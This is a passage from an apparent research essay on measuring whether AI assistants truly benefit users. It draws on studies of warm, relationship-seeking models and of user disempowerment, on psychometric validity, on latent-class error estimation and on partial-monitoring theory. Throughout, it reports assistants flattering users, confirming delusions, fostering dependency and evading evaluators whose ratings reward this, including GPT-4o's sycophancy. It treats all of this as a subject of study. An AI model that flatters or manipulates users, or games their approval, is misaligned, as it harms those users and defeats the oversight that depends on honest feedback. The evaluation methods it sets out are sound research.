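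The informed self looks more promising, because it would separate Bob, who has been misled, from the man who has discovered that he likes running. It works when a preference changes because someone has learned something. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, and that the new preferences need not be better informed. A woman may know everything about life in a convent and not want it, but then enter one and not want to leave. Her earlier and later selves are both informed, but they want different things. Even a stable, informed preference can be odd. Parfit discusses a man who could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. Anyone who thinks this man is making a mistake is judging him by something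 other than his informed preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each either rewards unwanted influence in some case or is too cautious to be of much use. One judges by the preferences the user would have developed without the assistant. Under this rule the assistant doesn't try to improve those preferences, and an evaluator would need to know how they would have changed without it. Another rule makes the assistant consider only the next step. This prevents slow manipulation, but the assistant still chooses clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct rule, although they note that people usually help one another acceptably without one.

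### Wanting more and liking less

These examples are invented, but researchers have tested whether an assistant can make people want it more without doing them any good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) relies on a distinction from the psychology of addiction. Liking is the pleasure people get from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they like less and less.

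The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They did this by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed personal interest in the user.

In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, and each person had a five- to ten-minute conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations were about personal and emotional matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and returned a month later. Almost nine in ten participants across the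 two trials finished.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the four-week trial. The first seven rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | about 11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | about 4 points |
| How likeable, average | 5.4 |
| How helpful, average | 0.2 (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3) |
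| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The gap in engagement shrank by 62%, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, attachment grew, with sadness at the end of conversations rising by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. The feeling of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this benefit also faded.

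An evaluator who went by what users had come to want would have picked the warm versions, which did them no measurable good. An ordinary one-session test would have favoured those versions by 11 points. Asking the same people a month later what they wanted would also have favoured them, because by then people wanted more AI companionship. Repeated use seems to have created that wish, since a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later. But helpfulness did not differ, and the intervals for emotional and social health rule out all but small effects over a month.

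The health comparison is between warm and cold versions, so it doesn't show how either compares with no AI. The closest evidence comes from people who had only one conversation. Those who discussed politics every day ended the month with somewhat better emotional health than this group, but those who discussed their feelings every day did not. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Within the four-week trial, however, emotional conversations also led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to a general-purpose assistant about feelings may take the place of something more useful.

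The evidence of growing attachment has weaknesses. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be sad to leave a pleasant routine without depending on it. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but on average this did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues also classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That figure alone doesn't show much, because about 68% of participants came to want the AI more and 41% came to like it less, so 28% would fit the pattern by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The random assignment gives better evidence. About one more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for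 every 11 when the warm version came with emotional conversations.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth. The median model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that, so ordinary assistants of the time were close to the level with the largest effects. But the participants were study volunteers, and people who seek out an AI companion may react differently. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, analysed 36,027 conversational turns from 52 users of the companion app Replika and found no correlation between how much users liked the chatbot and their well-being. A study of 52 people could easily miss a true correlation of 0.25.

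### When users hand over their judgement

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use of Claude in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. A patient who relies on a doctor for both facts and treatment has the same potential for disempowerment, even if the doctor never abuses that reliance.

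A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe on three scales. Potential for reality distortion is severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. Potential for value judgement distortion is severe if users systematically leave moral questions to the assistant, and potential for action distortion is severe if they hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

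| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. Counting only reality distortion, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential at the observed rate.

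These rates depend on the classifier. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a weak test on a four-level scale where severe cases are rare. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

The researchers then applied the same scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three scales, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential above average. They gave much lower ratings when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations above average. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

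The method itself partly explains the fall in ratings. The classifier often recognised an action as contrary to the user's values because she said she regretted it, and people who express regret are unlikely to press the thumbs-up. The exception is more informative because the signs of false belief did not depend on the user being unhappy. It is a real example of Bob's case, in which the person best placed to complain has come to agree with the assistant.

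Sharma and colleagues caution that people who rate conversations may differ from other users, that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also note that users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who is tired of deciding everything may be right to let the assistant choose her holiday, and even her words to a landlord. But someone who is losing confidence in her own judgement might also give a thumbs-up, so the rating can't be used to tell them apart.

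The researchers also checked whether the problem carries over into training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Preference models are trained to predict which replies people prefer, and companies use them to train assistants. This one was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. In this test, choosing the replies it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much.

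### Hindsight and regret

Ratings might be more trustworthy if users gave them after seeing what followed from the assistant's reply. Immediate feedback depends on the user's guess about the consequences, and the reply can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had evaluators rate each reply after seeing its simulated consequences. In tests with assistants that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses, those trained on these hindsight ratings served users' goals better than those trained on immediate ones.

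Hindsight helps most when the consequences are clear and the user's standard stays the same. A shopper who wanted a television with a certain feature can see whether the one she bought has it. In the sister's case, later endorsement would at least reflect her brother's reply, which the thumbs-up cannot. Hindsight can also reveal a mistake that the company would otherwise repeat, as when users who sent messages written by Claude felt that the words weren't theirs.

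But some users never find out. The brother may not answer, and she may never learn that he thought a machine wrote her message. Parfit argues that if people strongly want not to be deceived, then on one plausible theory deception is bad for them even if they never discover it. Such a user would still say she was satisfied in a later survey.

Other users change their minds because the assistant has won them over. Carroll and colleagues point out that the usual training on human ratings already resembles judging by the later self, because people compare replies after reading them. A reply can earn a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding information, as OpenAI found on a large scale with GPT-4o. A rater asked a month later has more facts, but the assistant has also had more time to influence her.

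Regret rates can favor the more harmful assistant when some users never learn of the harm or come to approve of it. Suppose two versions of an assistant each help 1,000 people with a difficult message to a relative. The first harms 150 of them, who all find out and regret using it. The second harms 300, but 100 never find out and another 100 come to believe that the relative deserved the message. Only the remaining 100 regret using it, so the second version has a regret rate of 10%, compared with 15% for the first, although it harmed twice as many people.

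A lack of regret is also weak evidence that someone chose the better option. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it, but he would not have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret proved that a choice was best, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit instead compares how glad he would have been in each case. An evaluator can similarly assign users at random to DRAFT or ASK and later ask both groups how glad they are, instead of asking one group whether they have regrets. This solves the problem in the *Lear* example, but the billionaire's pill remains a problem because it would make people very glad.

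Evaluators can make it harder for an assistant to distort users' later endorsement. They could ask users at the start what a good result would be, and later judge the result by that description as well as by the users' current views. Cases where the two judgments differ need a closer look, though a difference would not prove manipulation. Evaluators could also tell a random half of users relevant facts, such as how recipients reacted to similar messages, before asking all users whether they endorse what they did. If endorsement is much lower in the informed half, some of the other half's endorsement depends on not knowing those facts. Where the assistant may have distorted users' beliefs, evaluators can often check those beliefs against the evidence instead of relying on endorsement. These methods don't settle cases in which a user knows the facts but has come to care about different things.

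### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should aim to meet the standards that fit its role, rather than to satisfy preferences, much as we expect certain conduct from a good human assistant whatever the client wants that day. A good assistant would still have to find out what the user wants, but would treat those preferences as evidence, not as the final test.

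They suggest several standards for a general-purpose assistant. It should not assume that it knows what the user values, or that a preference in one part of her life applies to another. When a choice is hard, it should help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It should not manipulate her values, but should leave her free to change them through reflection and exploration. It should also respect other people's interests, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from doing harm and refuse to help her.

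Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already train assistants partly on judgements about whether a reply meets a standard, although researchers often call these judgements preferences. The people who rate replies for training are usually asked how helpful, truthful or harmless a reply is, not which reply they would personally enjoy.

This approach handles the drug case easily, since a good assistant doesn't make people dependent in order to satisfy them, even if doing so would fulfil many desires. It also lets the evaluator consider the brother, even though he never rates anything. And an evaluator can apply many of the standards to a transcript without knowing how the sister's month would have gone otherwise. For example, if the assistant told her that her brother was a narcissist, based only on her account, it did badly even if she was delighted and the two later made up.

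The most important standard for changing preferences, that an assistant may influence values only in acceptable ways, is also the vaguest, because it does not define which ways are acceptable. Deciding that takes the same judgement as distinguishing the fitness coach from the conspiracy theories. Lying and flattery are easy to rule out. It is harder to decide whether an assistant should keep encouraging a user to write her own letters after she has twice asked it to stop, since stopping would respect her current wishes but trying once more may be better for her growth.

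Good conduct also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. An assistant could discuss a user's feelings with her every day, honestly and without manipulation, and still take up time she would have been better off spending with friends. Kirk and colleagues' results on emotional conversations suggest this is a real possibility, and a company that checked only transcripts would miss it.

### Who checks the standards

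Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an assistant affects to negotiate its standards. Ideally, the standards would be justified to each of them on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a single ranking of all possible outcomes. This is plausible, since people who disagree about whether the sister should apologise can still agree that the assistant shouldn't lie to her. Where real negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow standards that people would hypothetically agree to. Somebody then has to decide what the others would have accepted, and a company making that decision has an interest in the result.

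A simple majority would not be enough, because if most raters don't notice an insult to a minority, an assistant trained on their ratings won't avoid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, who may also know most about it. For messages to estranged relatives, this would mean asking people who have received such messages as well as people who have sent them.

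Evaluators can also test a standard by its consequences. A company that believes an assistant should ask questions before drafting an emotional message can apply that rule to a randomly chosen group of users, then later compare their regret, well-being and accuracy of beliefs with those of other users. Each of these measures is flawed in a different way, so a standard that did badly on all of them would be hard to defend, unless its purpose was to protect somebody other than the user.

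Agreement about the standards may change as people use assistants. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with the warm versions moved people's view of the AI about 14 points from "tool" towards "friend" on a 100-point scale, and raised their belief that AI systems are really conscious by about 5 points. People who regard an assistant as a friend may accept, or even demand, conduct they would have thought improper in a tool. A company that surveyed only its regular users about how an assistant should behave would be asking people whose views the assistant had helped to form.

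The company could compare regular users' answers with those of people who rarely use assistants, and with what the regular users said before they began. A better test would be to randomly assign new users to different versions and see whether their standards diverge. If they do, the company will know its product is changing the standards, but it will still have to decide which group to believe. New users may object to things experience would show to be harmless, and regular users may have stopped noticing things they were right to mind.

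## Checking a measure when there is no correct answer to check it against

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, since nobody can look up how anxious or creative a person is. They call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the intended construct.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers can support a test by deriving predictions from a theory of the construct and checking them. In their invented example, students' test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The case for anxiety gets stronger if the scores match other people's ratings of how tense each student is, fall in the expected order across psychiatric diagnoses, and are unrelated to social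 class or career plans.

If a prediction fails, the problem may be the test, the measure used to check it, or the theory. If every prediction succeeds, researchers can keep using the test, but they haven't proved that it measures anxiety.

A measure can become more trustworthy than whatever people first checked it against. People accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Its readings then proved steadier than that sense and fit laws about melting points and gas pressure, so today we trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A survey of users' later views might replace thumbs-up ratings in the same way, though nobody has found laws of user benefit as regular as those about melting points.

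Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. Researchers measure several qualities, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same quality by different methods should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different qualities, even when those share a method (discriminant validity).

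Many psychological tests have agreed poorly with other measures of the same trait. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had probably recorded a general impression of each child. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

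Suppose a company wants to measure how much its assistant benefits users. It tries two surveys, both given a month after each conversation. Survey A asks how helpful the assistant was. Survey B shows users what they said they wanted at the start and asks how close they came to it. Independent readers, who see the conversation and what happened afterwards, rate both the benefit to the user and the assistant's charm. Users also rate its charm. The correlations might look like this.

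| Survey score compared with | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating of benefit | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Users' own rating of charm | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Readers' rating of charm | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Survey A is more closely related to charm than to benefit, even when other people rate the charm, so the company should drop it. Survey B narrowly passes. The result would mean less if an LLM judge replaced the readers, because developers may have trained the judge on the approval of people much like the users, in which case both methods would be biased toward charm.

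An experiment can test the same distinction by changing only one of the two qualities. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users found the warm versions more likeable than the cold ones but about equally helpful. This is good evidence that users can distinguish likeability from helpfulness, at least when they rate both.

Researchers often skip this work. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists do what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI evaluation has the same problem. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that more than half of 445 language-model benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and that nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

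Some reliability statistics can be calculated from one set of scores, without correct answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) checked three of them in a case where correct verdicts were available. One statistic was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have looked no more reliable than the real one. The statistic mostly reflects how much the judged answers differ from one another. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself requires either correct labels or a comparison between several judges or prompts.

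### Two imperfect tests in two populations

Medical researchers have a method for estimating how often two tests are wrong without ever learning who is ill. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give both tests to everyone in two populations. Their method has three assumptions:

- The disease is more common in one population than in the other.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
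- Among people with the disease, and among people without it, the two tests make their errors independently. This is called conditional independence.

Two tests can give four combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination must add up to 1, so each population gives three independent proportions, and two populations give six. There are also six unknowns: the disease rate in each population, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

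For an assistant, the "disease" could be harm from a conversation, and the two tests could be a classifier that reads the transcript and a survey that asks about regret a month later. Suppose the assistant harms 10% of users who ask about work and 40% of those who ask about family quarrels. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and the survey 0.70 and 0.95. The evaluator knows none of these figures. If $p$ is the rate of harm, the share of users whom both tests flag is

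$$p \times 0.80 \times 0.70 + (1-p) \times 0.10 \times 0.05$$

Similar formulas give the other combinations. For every 10,000 users in each group, the evaluator would see the following.

| Result | Work | Family quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag harm | 605 | 2,270 |
| Only the classifier does | 1,095 | 1,530 |
| Only the survey does | 545 | 830 |
| Neither does | 7,755 | 5,370 |

She can recover the rates of harm in three steps.

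1. The classifier flags 17% of the work group and 38% of the family group, a gap of 0.21. The survey flags 11.5% and 31%, a gap of 0.195. The product of the two gaps is 0.04095.
2. If the tests were unrelated, both would flag 0.17 × 0.115 = 1.955% of the work group. They actually flag 6.05%, an excess of 0.04095. In the family group, the excess is 0.227 − 0.38 × 0.31 = 0.1092.
3. Under the method's assumptions, the excess in a group divided by the product of the gaps equals $p(1-p)/(p_2-p_1)^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of harm in the two groups. This ratio is 1 for the work group and 2.67 for the family group. Solving the two equations gives $p_1 = 0.10$ and $p_2 = 0.40$.

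The classifier's error rates follow. Its flag rate rises by 21 points when harm rises by 30, so it would rise by 70 points if harm rose from 0% to 100%. The flag rate would be 10% when no one is harmed and 80% when everyone is, which matches the classifier's true specificity and sensitivity.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which the assistant harms 90% and 60% of users and both tests are worse than guessing. The evaluator has to rule this out by assuming that her tests are better than guessing.

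Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Researchers in the sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The agreement is impressive, especially because both were skin tests, and Hui and Walter thought it most reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the culture was close to a gold standard, and evaluators have nothing comparable for measuring the harm an assistant does.

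### When both tests miss the same people

Now suppose the assistant flattered a fifth of the harmed users so well that they regret nothing and their conversations look friendly and helpful. Both tests flag these users no more often than unharmed ones. Each test's overall sensitivity stays the same because it flags more of the other harmed users. The method then gives these results.

| | True value | Estimate |
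|---|---|---|
| Harm, work group | 10% | 8% |
| Harm, family group | 40% | 32% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| Survey's sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The specificities are still correct, but the estimated harm is too low and both tests look better than they are, because the method counts the flattered users as unharmed. These estimates fit all six proportions perfectly, so nothing in the data reveals the error. Extra tests would not help if flattered users looked unharmed on those tests too.

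Like a simple regret rate, the method can favour the more harmful of two versions. Suppose the old version harms 20% of users, and flattery hides a tenth of those cases from the method. Suppose also that the new version harms 25%, and flattery hides two fifths of those cases. The method would report a harm rate of 18% for the old version and 15% for the new one.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, point out that medical tests tend to miss the same mild cases, because severe cases are easier for every test to detect. In their simulations, estimates were biased when the model wrongly assumed that the tests' errors were independent. Treating one imperfect test as a gold standard also biased the estimates, making the other tests look at least 10 percentage points less specific than they were. They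 recommend models that allow for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists.

With more than two tests, researchers can look for pairs that agree more often than the fitted model predicts, but this works poorly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million data sets with four tests, where only tests 1 and 2 shared errors. The usual plots identified that pair 12% of the time, but 65% of the time they wrongly pointed to tests 3 and 4. Assuming that the tests' errors were independent typically overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by 9 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40.

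*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes much the same check for panels of LLM judges, then moves on to models that allow the judges to share errors. Given the medical results, a company should not rely on the check to identify which judges share errors. It would do better to decide this in advance from how developers built the judges, assuming that those trained on similar data make similar errors.

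The assumption that error rates are equal is also doubtful. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the behaviour being judged, so evaluators generally can't apply error rates measured on one AI agent to another. For example, a classifier that catches harm in blunt conversations about work may miss it in tender conversations about family.

### Learning what feedback means

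Hui and Walter's evaluator knows which result of each test is supposed to indicate harm. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. One of its examples is a smart speaker in a home where people show pleasure and annoyance in their own ways. The speaker hears a request, replies, and then hears a reaction, such as a laugh or a sigh. The reward is 1 if the reply was good and 0 if it wasn't, but the speaker never observes the reward. It has to learn at the same time what the reactions mean and which replies are good.

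The central assumption is that the reaction depends only on the reward. Once we know whether the reply was good, the request and the reply tell us nothing more about how the person will react. The learner also needs a policy that it knows to be bad, such as replying at random. It then looks for a policy $\pi$, and a decoder $\psi$ that turns reactions into guesses about the reward, which together make the decoded reward as far as possible above that of the bad policy. Under the assumption,

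$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta_\psi$$

where $V(\pi,\psi)$ is the average decoded reward, $V(\pi)$ is the average true reward, and $\Delta_\psi$ is the decoder's average guess after good replies minus its average guess after bad ones. Because $\Delta_\psi$ is the same for every policy, any decoder with a positive $\Delta_\psi$ puts the policies in the right order.

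For example, suppose people laugh after 70% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, and the decoder counts a laugh as a success.

| Policy | Good replies | Laughs |
|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 10% | 25% |
| Policy A | 60% | 50% |
| Policy B | 80% | 60% |

The learner sees only the laughs, but it correctly ranks B above A without knowing the 70% or the 20%.

The bad policy is necessary because laughter might have meant mockery. Under that reading, the replies that people laugh at least would look best. If random replies are nearly always wrong, a good policy can be much better than random, but no policy can be much worse. The correct reading therefore gives the largest gap, provided the bad policy is bad enough. When there are only two replies to choose from, a random choice is never bad enough, because it picks the better reply half the time. To use this method to find out whether DRAFT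 or ASK is better, a company would need a third policy that it knows is much worse than the better of the two.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The learner guessed the digit and then saw a picture of a one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong, without being told what either picture meant. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a learner that observed the reward directly. However, the experiment was designed so that these pictures satisfied the assumption.

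An assistant that influences its users breaks the assumption. Suppose policy A flatters people, so they laugh after 90% of its good replies and 60% of its bad ones. If 60% of its replies are good, they now laugh 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the time, and A ranks above B although its replies are worse.

Later work relaxes the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the action as well as the reward, and *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) lets it depend on the context, such as which user is reacting. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the personalised version to interactions with several steps. But *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) cites a proof that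 learning is impossible without some assumption linking feedback to reward. Flattery is a hard case because its effect depends on both the reply and the person. Xie and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same over time, but a user who talks to an assistant every day may come to laugh at different things.

### When feedback can rank actions at all

Partial monitoring is the study of whether a given kind of feedback could ever show which action is better, however long the learner tries. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes each problem with two tables that the learner knows in advance. One gives the loss from each action under each possible outcome, and the other gives the feedback. The learner sees only the feedback, not the outcome or the loss.

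The learner can compare actions $a$ and $b$ if there is a way to assign a number $w$ to each piece of feedback from each action $c$, so that the numbers always add up to the difference in loss:

$$L(a,o) - L(b,o) = \sum_{c} w\big(c, H(c,o)\big) \quad \text{for every outcome } o$$

Here $L$ is the loss table and $H$ is the feedback table. A problem is globally observable if it meets this condition for every pair of actions.

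Suppose some users who ask for a difficult message know what they want to say and others don't.

| Action | Loss if she knows | Loss if she doesn't | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | 0 | 1 | Thumbs-up either way |
| ASK | 0.2 | 0.2 | Thumbs-up either way |

The loss from DRAFT minus the loss from ASK is −0.2 for a user who knows and 0.8 for one who doesn't. But both users give the same feedback, so the numbers assigned to it must have the same sum for both, and that sum cannot equal both differences. Bartók and colleagues call such problems hopeless. In the worst case, the total extra loss compared with always taking the better action grows in proportion to the number of users.

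Better feedback can reduce the extra loss. If users' answers to ASK's questions reveal whether they know what they want to say, then each use of ASK also shows the loss DRAFT would have caused. The problem is then "easy", and the extra loss over $T$ users grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. If only a long interview can reveal whether users know what they want to say, and the interview is worse for them than ASK, the problem is "hard" and the extra loss grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the extra loss over a million users is about 1,000 in the easy problem, 10,000 in the hard one and 1,000,000 in the hopeless one. There are also trivial problems, in which one action is best whatever happens.

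*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to companies that use a cheap language model for some requests and an expensive one for others. A company that sends the user the cheap model's answer can learn whether it was wrong only by also paying for the expensive model's answer, which Balagopalan and colleagues treat as correct. A company that evaluates personal advice has no model whose answers it can treat as correct.

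Even a small gap in the feedback can make a problem hopeless. In an example from Bartók and colleagues, one action has losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 under six outcomes, and the other has the same losses in reverse order. The learner can identify the first four outcomes but can't tell the fifth from the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs 45% of the time and the fifth or sixth occurs the other 55%. If it is always the fifth, the first action is better, with an average loss of 3.2 against 3.8. If it is always the sixth, the second action is better, with 3.25 against 3.75. An evaluator would be in this position if she could see that a conversation had harmed someone but not how badly.

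The standard theory also requires that the learner's actions do not affect later outcomes. An assistant breaks this condition if its drafts leave users less sure of what they want to say, because that increases the number of users whom drafts harm. If it changes what users care about, the loss table changes too. So even feedback that meets the formal condition may not be enough to rank the policies of an influential assistant. The evaluator needs some knowledge that the feedback does not contain, as with the goals that Armstrong and Mindermann could not separate from biases.

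### Tests with a known answer

A company can create a case where it knows the right answer by deliberately building a worse version of its assistant. It could, for example, tell the assistant to agree with everything users say and to hide any doubts about their plans. It then runs this version alongside the normal one and scores both with each proposed measure. The company should reject any measure that scores the flattering version higher, because it already knows that version is worse.

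Cronbach and Meehl describe similar checks on measures of people. Two psychologists checked a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing the scores of churchgoers and people who didn't go. Similar scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale, even though attending church isn't the same as having a favourable attitude to it. In another case, a researcher found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze but not on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning.

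OpenAI's GPT-4o update was an accidental test of this kind, and neither the offline evaluations nor the A/B test detected the model's flattery. If OpenAI had deliberately built a flattering version a year earlier, it could easily have discovered this weakness in its measures.

The bad version has to be worse by every reasonable account of what the assistant should serve. Flattery alone may not qualify, because someone who thinks only felt well-being matters could argue that harmless compliments are good for people. Flattery that leads users to send messages based on false beliefs is more likely to qualify. The harm also has to be small, because real people will use this version. The company could recruit volunteers who know that some versions are faulty, keep the test short and tell everyone afterwards which version they had. It could also reuse versions it has already withdrawn, or run the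 measures on old conversations.

Testing a measure on assistants that are bad to different degrees is more informative than testing it on one bad assistant. Kirk and colleagues produced a series of assistants by adding different amounts of warmth, and a company could do the same with flattery. A good measure should give steadily lower scores as the flattery increases. The company should also include a version that praises users only when they deserve it. Otherwise a judge that marks down every compliment would pass the test without being able to recognise harm.

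Passing one of these tests proves much less than failing it. A measure that chose between versions at random would pass one test half the time and five independent tests about 3% of the time. But five versions that all flatter users are not independent tests, because a measure that detects flattery will pass all five and may still miss an assistant that makes people dependent on it. The deliberately bad version, such as the "unhelpful" policy in Causal Judge Evaluation, is also usually cruder than anything a company would release by mistake, so passing is little evidence of how well a judge can separate two good assistants.

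A measure that has passed its known-answer tests can also stop being valid once developers train the assistant to score well on it. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with coaching pupils for a test. If the pupils' schoolwork improves along with their scores, the test is measuring something real, but if only the scores rise, it has poor validity. A company should therefore repeat the known-answer tests after each round of training, using new bad versions of the assistant that its developers have not seen.

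### Bounds

After tests like these, several measures and several accounts of the true objective will usually remain consistent with the evidence. An evaluator can keep them all and report the range of results they produce, rather than choosing one.

Cronbach and Meehl took this approach to validity, estimating it as a range. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, roughly 36% of the variation is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%. This range is wide and its lower end is tentative, but reporting it is more honest than reporting a single figure.

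The same approach helps with the flattered users. Suppose the company can't tell what share of harmed users its tests miss in this way, but has good reason to think it is at most 40%. An estimate of 8% then means the true rate of harm is between 8% and 8%/0.6 = 13.3%, and an estimate of 32% means it is between 32% and 53.3%. These ranges don't overlap, so family conversations do more harm than conversations about work, even though the company doesn't know either rate exactly. But for the two versions with estimates of 18% and 15%, the ranges are 18% to 30% and 15% to 25%, which overlap, so the company can't say which version is more harmful.

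*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a similar policy for LLM judges. Evaluators should correct a judge's scores only where their calibration data cover the agent being scored, and otherwise report a set of possible values. When ranking several agents, they should report every rank each agent could hold, such as "first or second", rather than a single order.

To account for uncertainty about the objective, the evaluator also estimates how much better DRAFT is than ASK under each account, with a range for each estimate, and calls one policy better only if it wins under every account. The table shows invented results for two kinds of user. A positive number means DRAFT is better, and each account has its own scale.

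| Account of the objective | Users who have said what they want to write | Users who have not |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | +12 to +25 | +5 to +20 |
| Informed preferences | +2 to +12 | −25 to −8 |
| Felt well-being | +1 to +7 | −9 to +3 |
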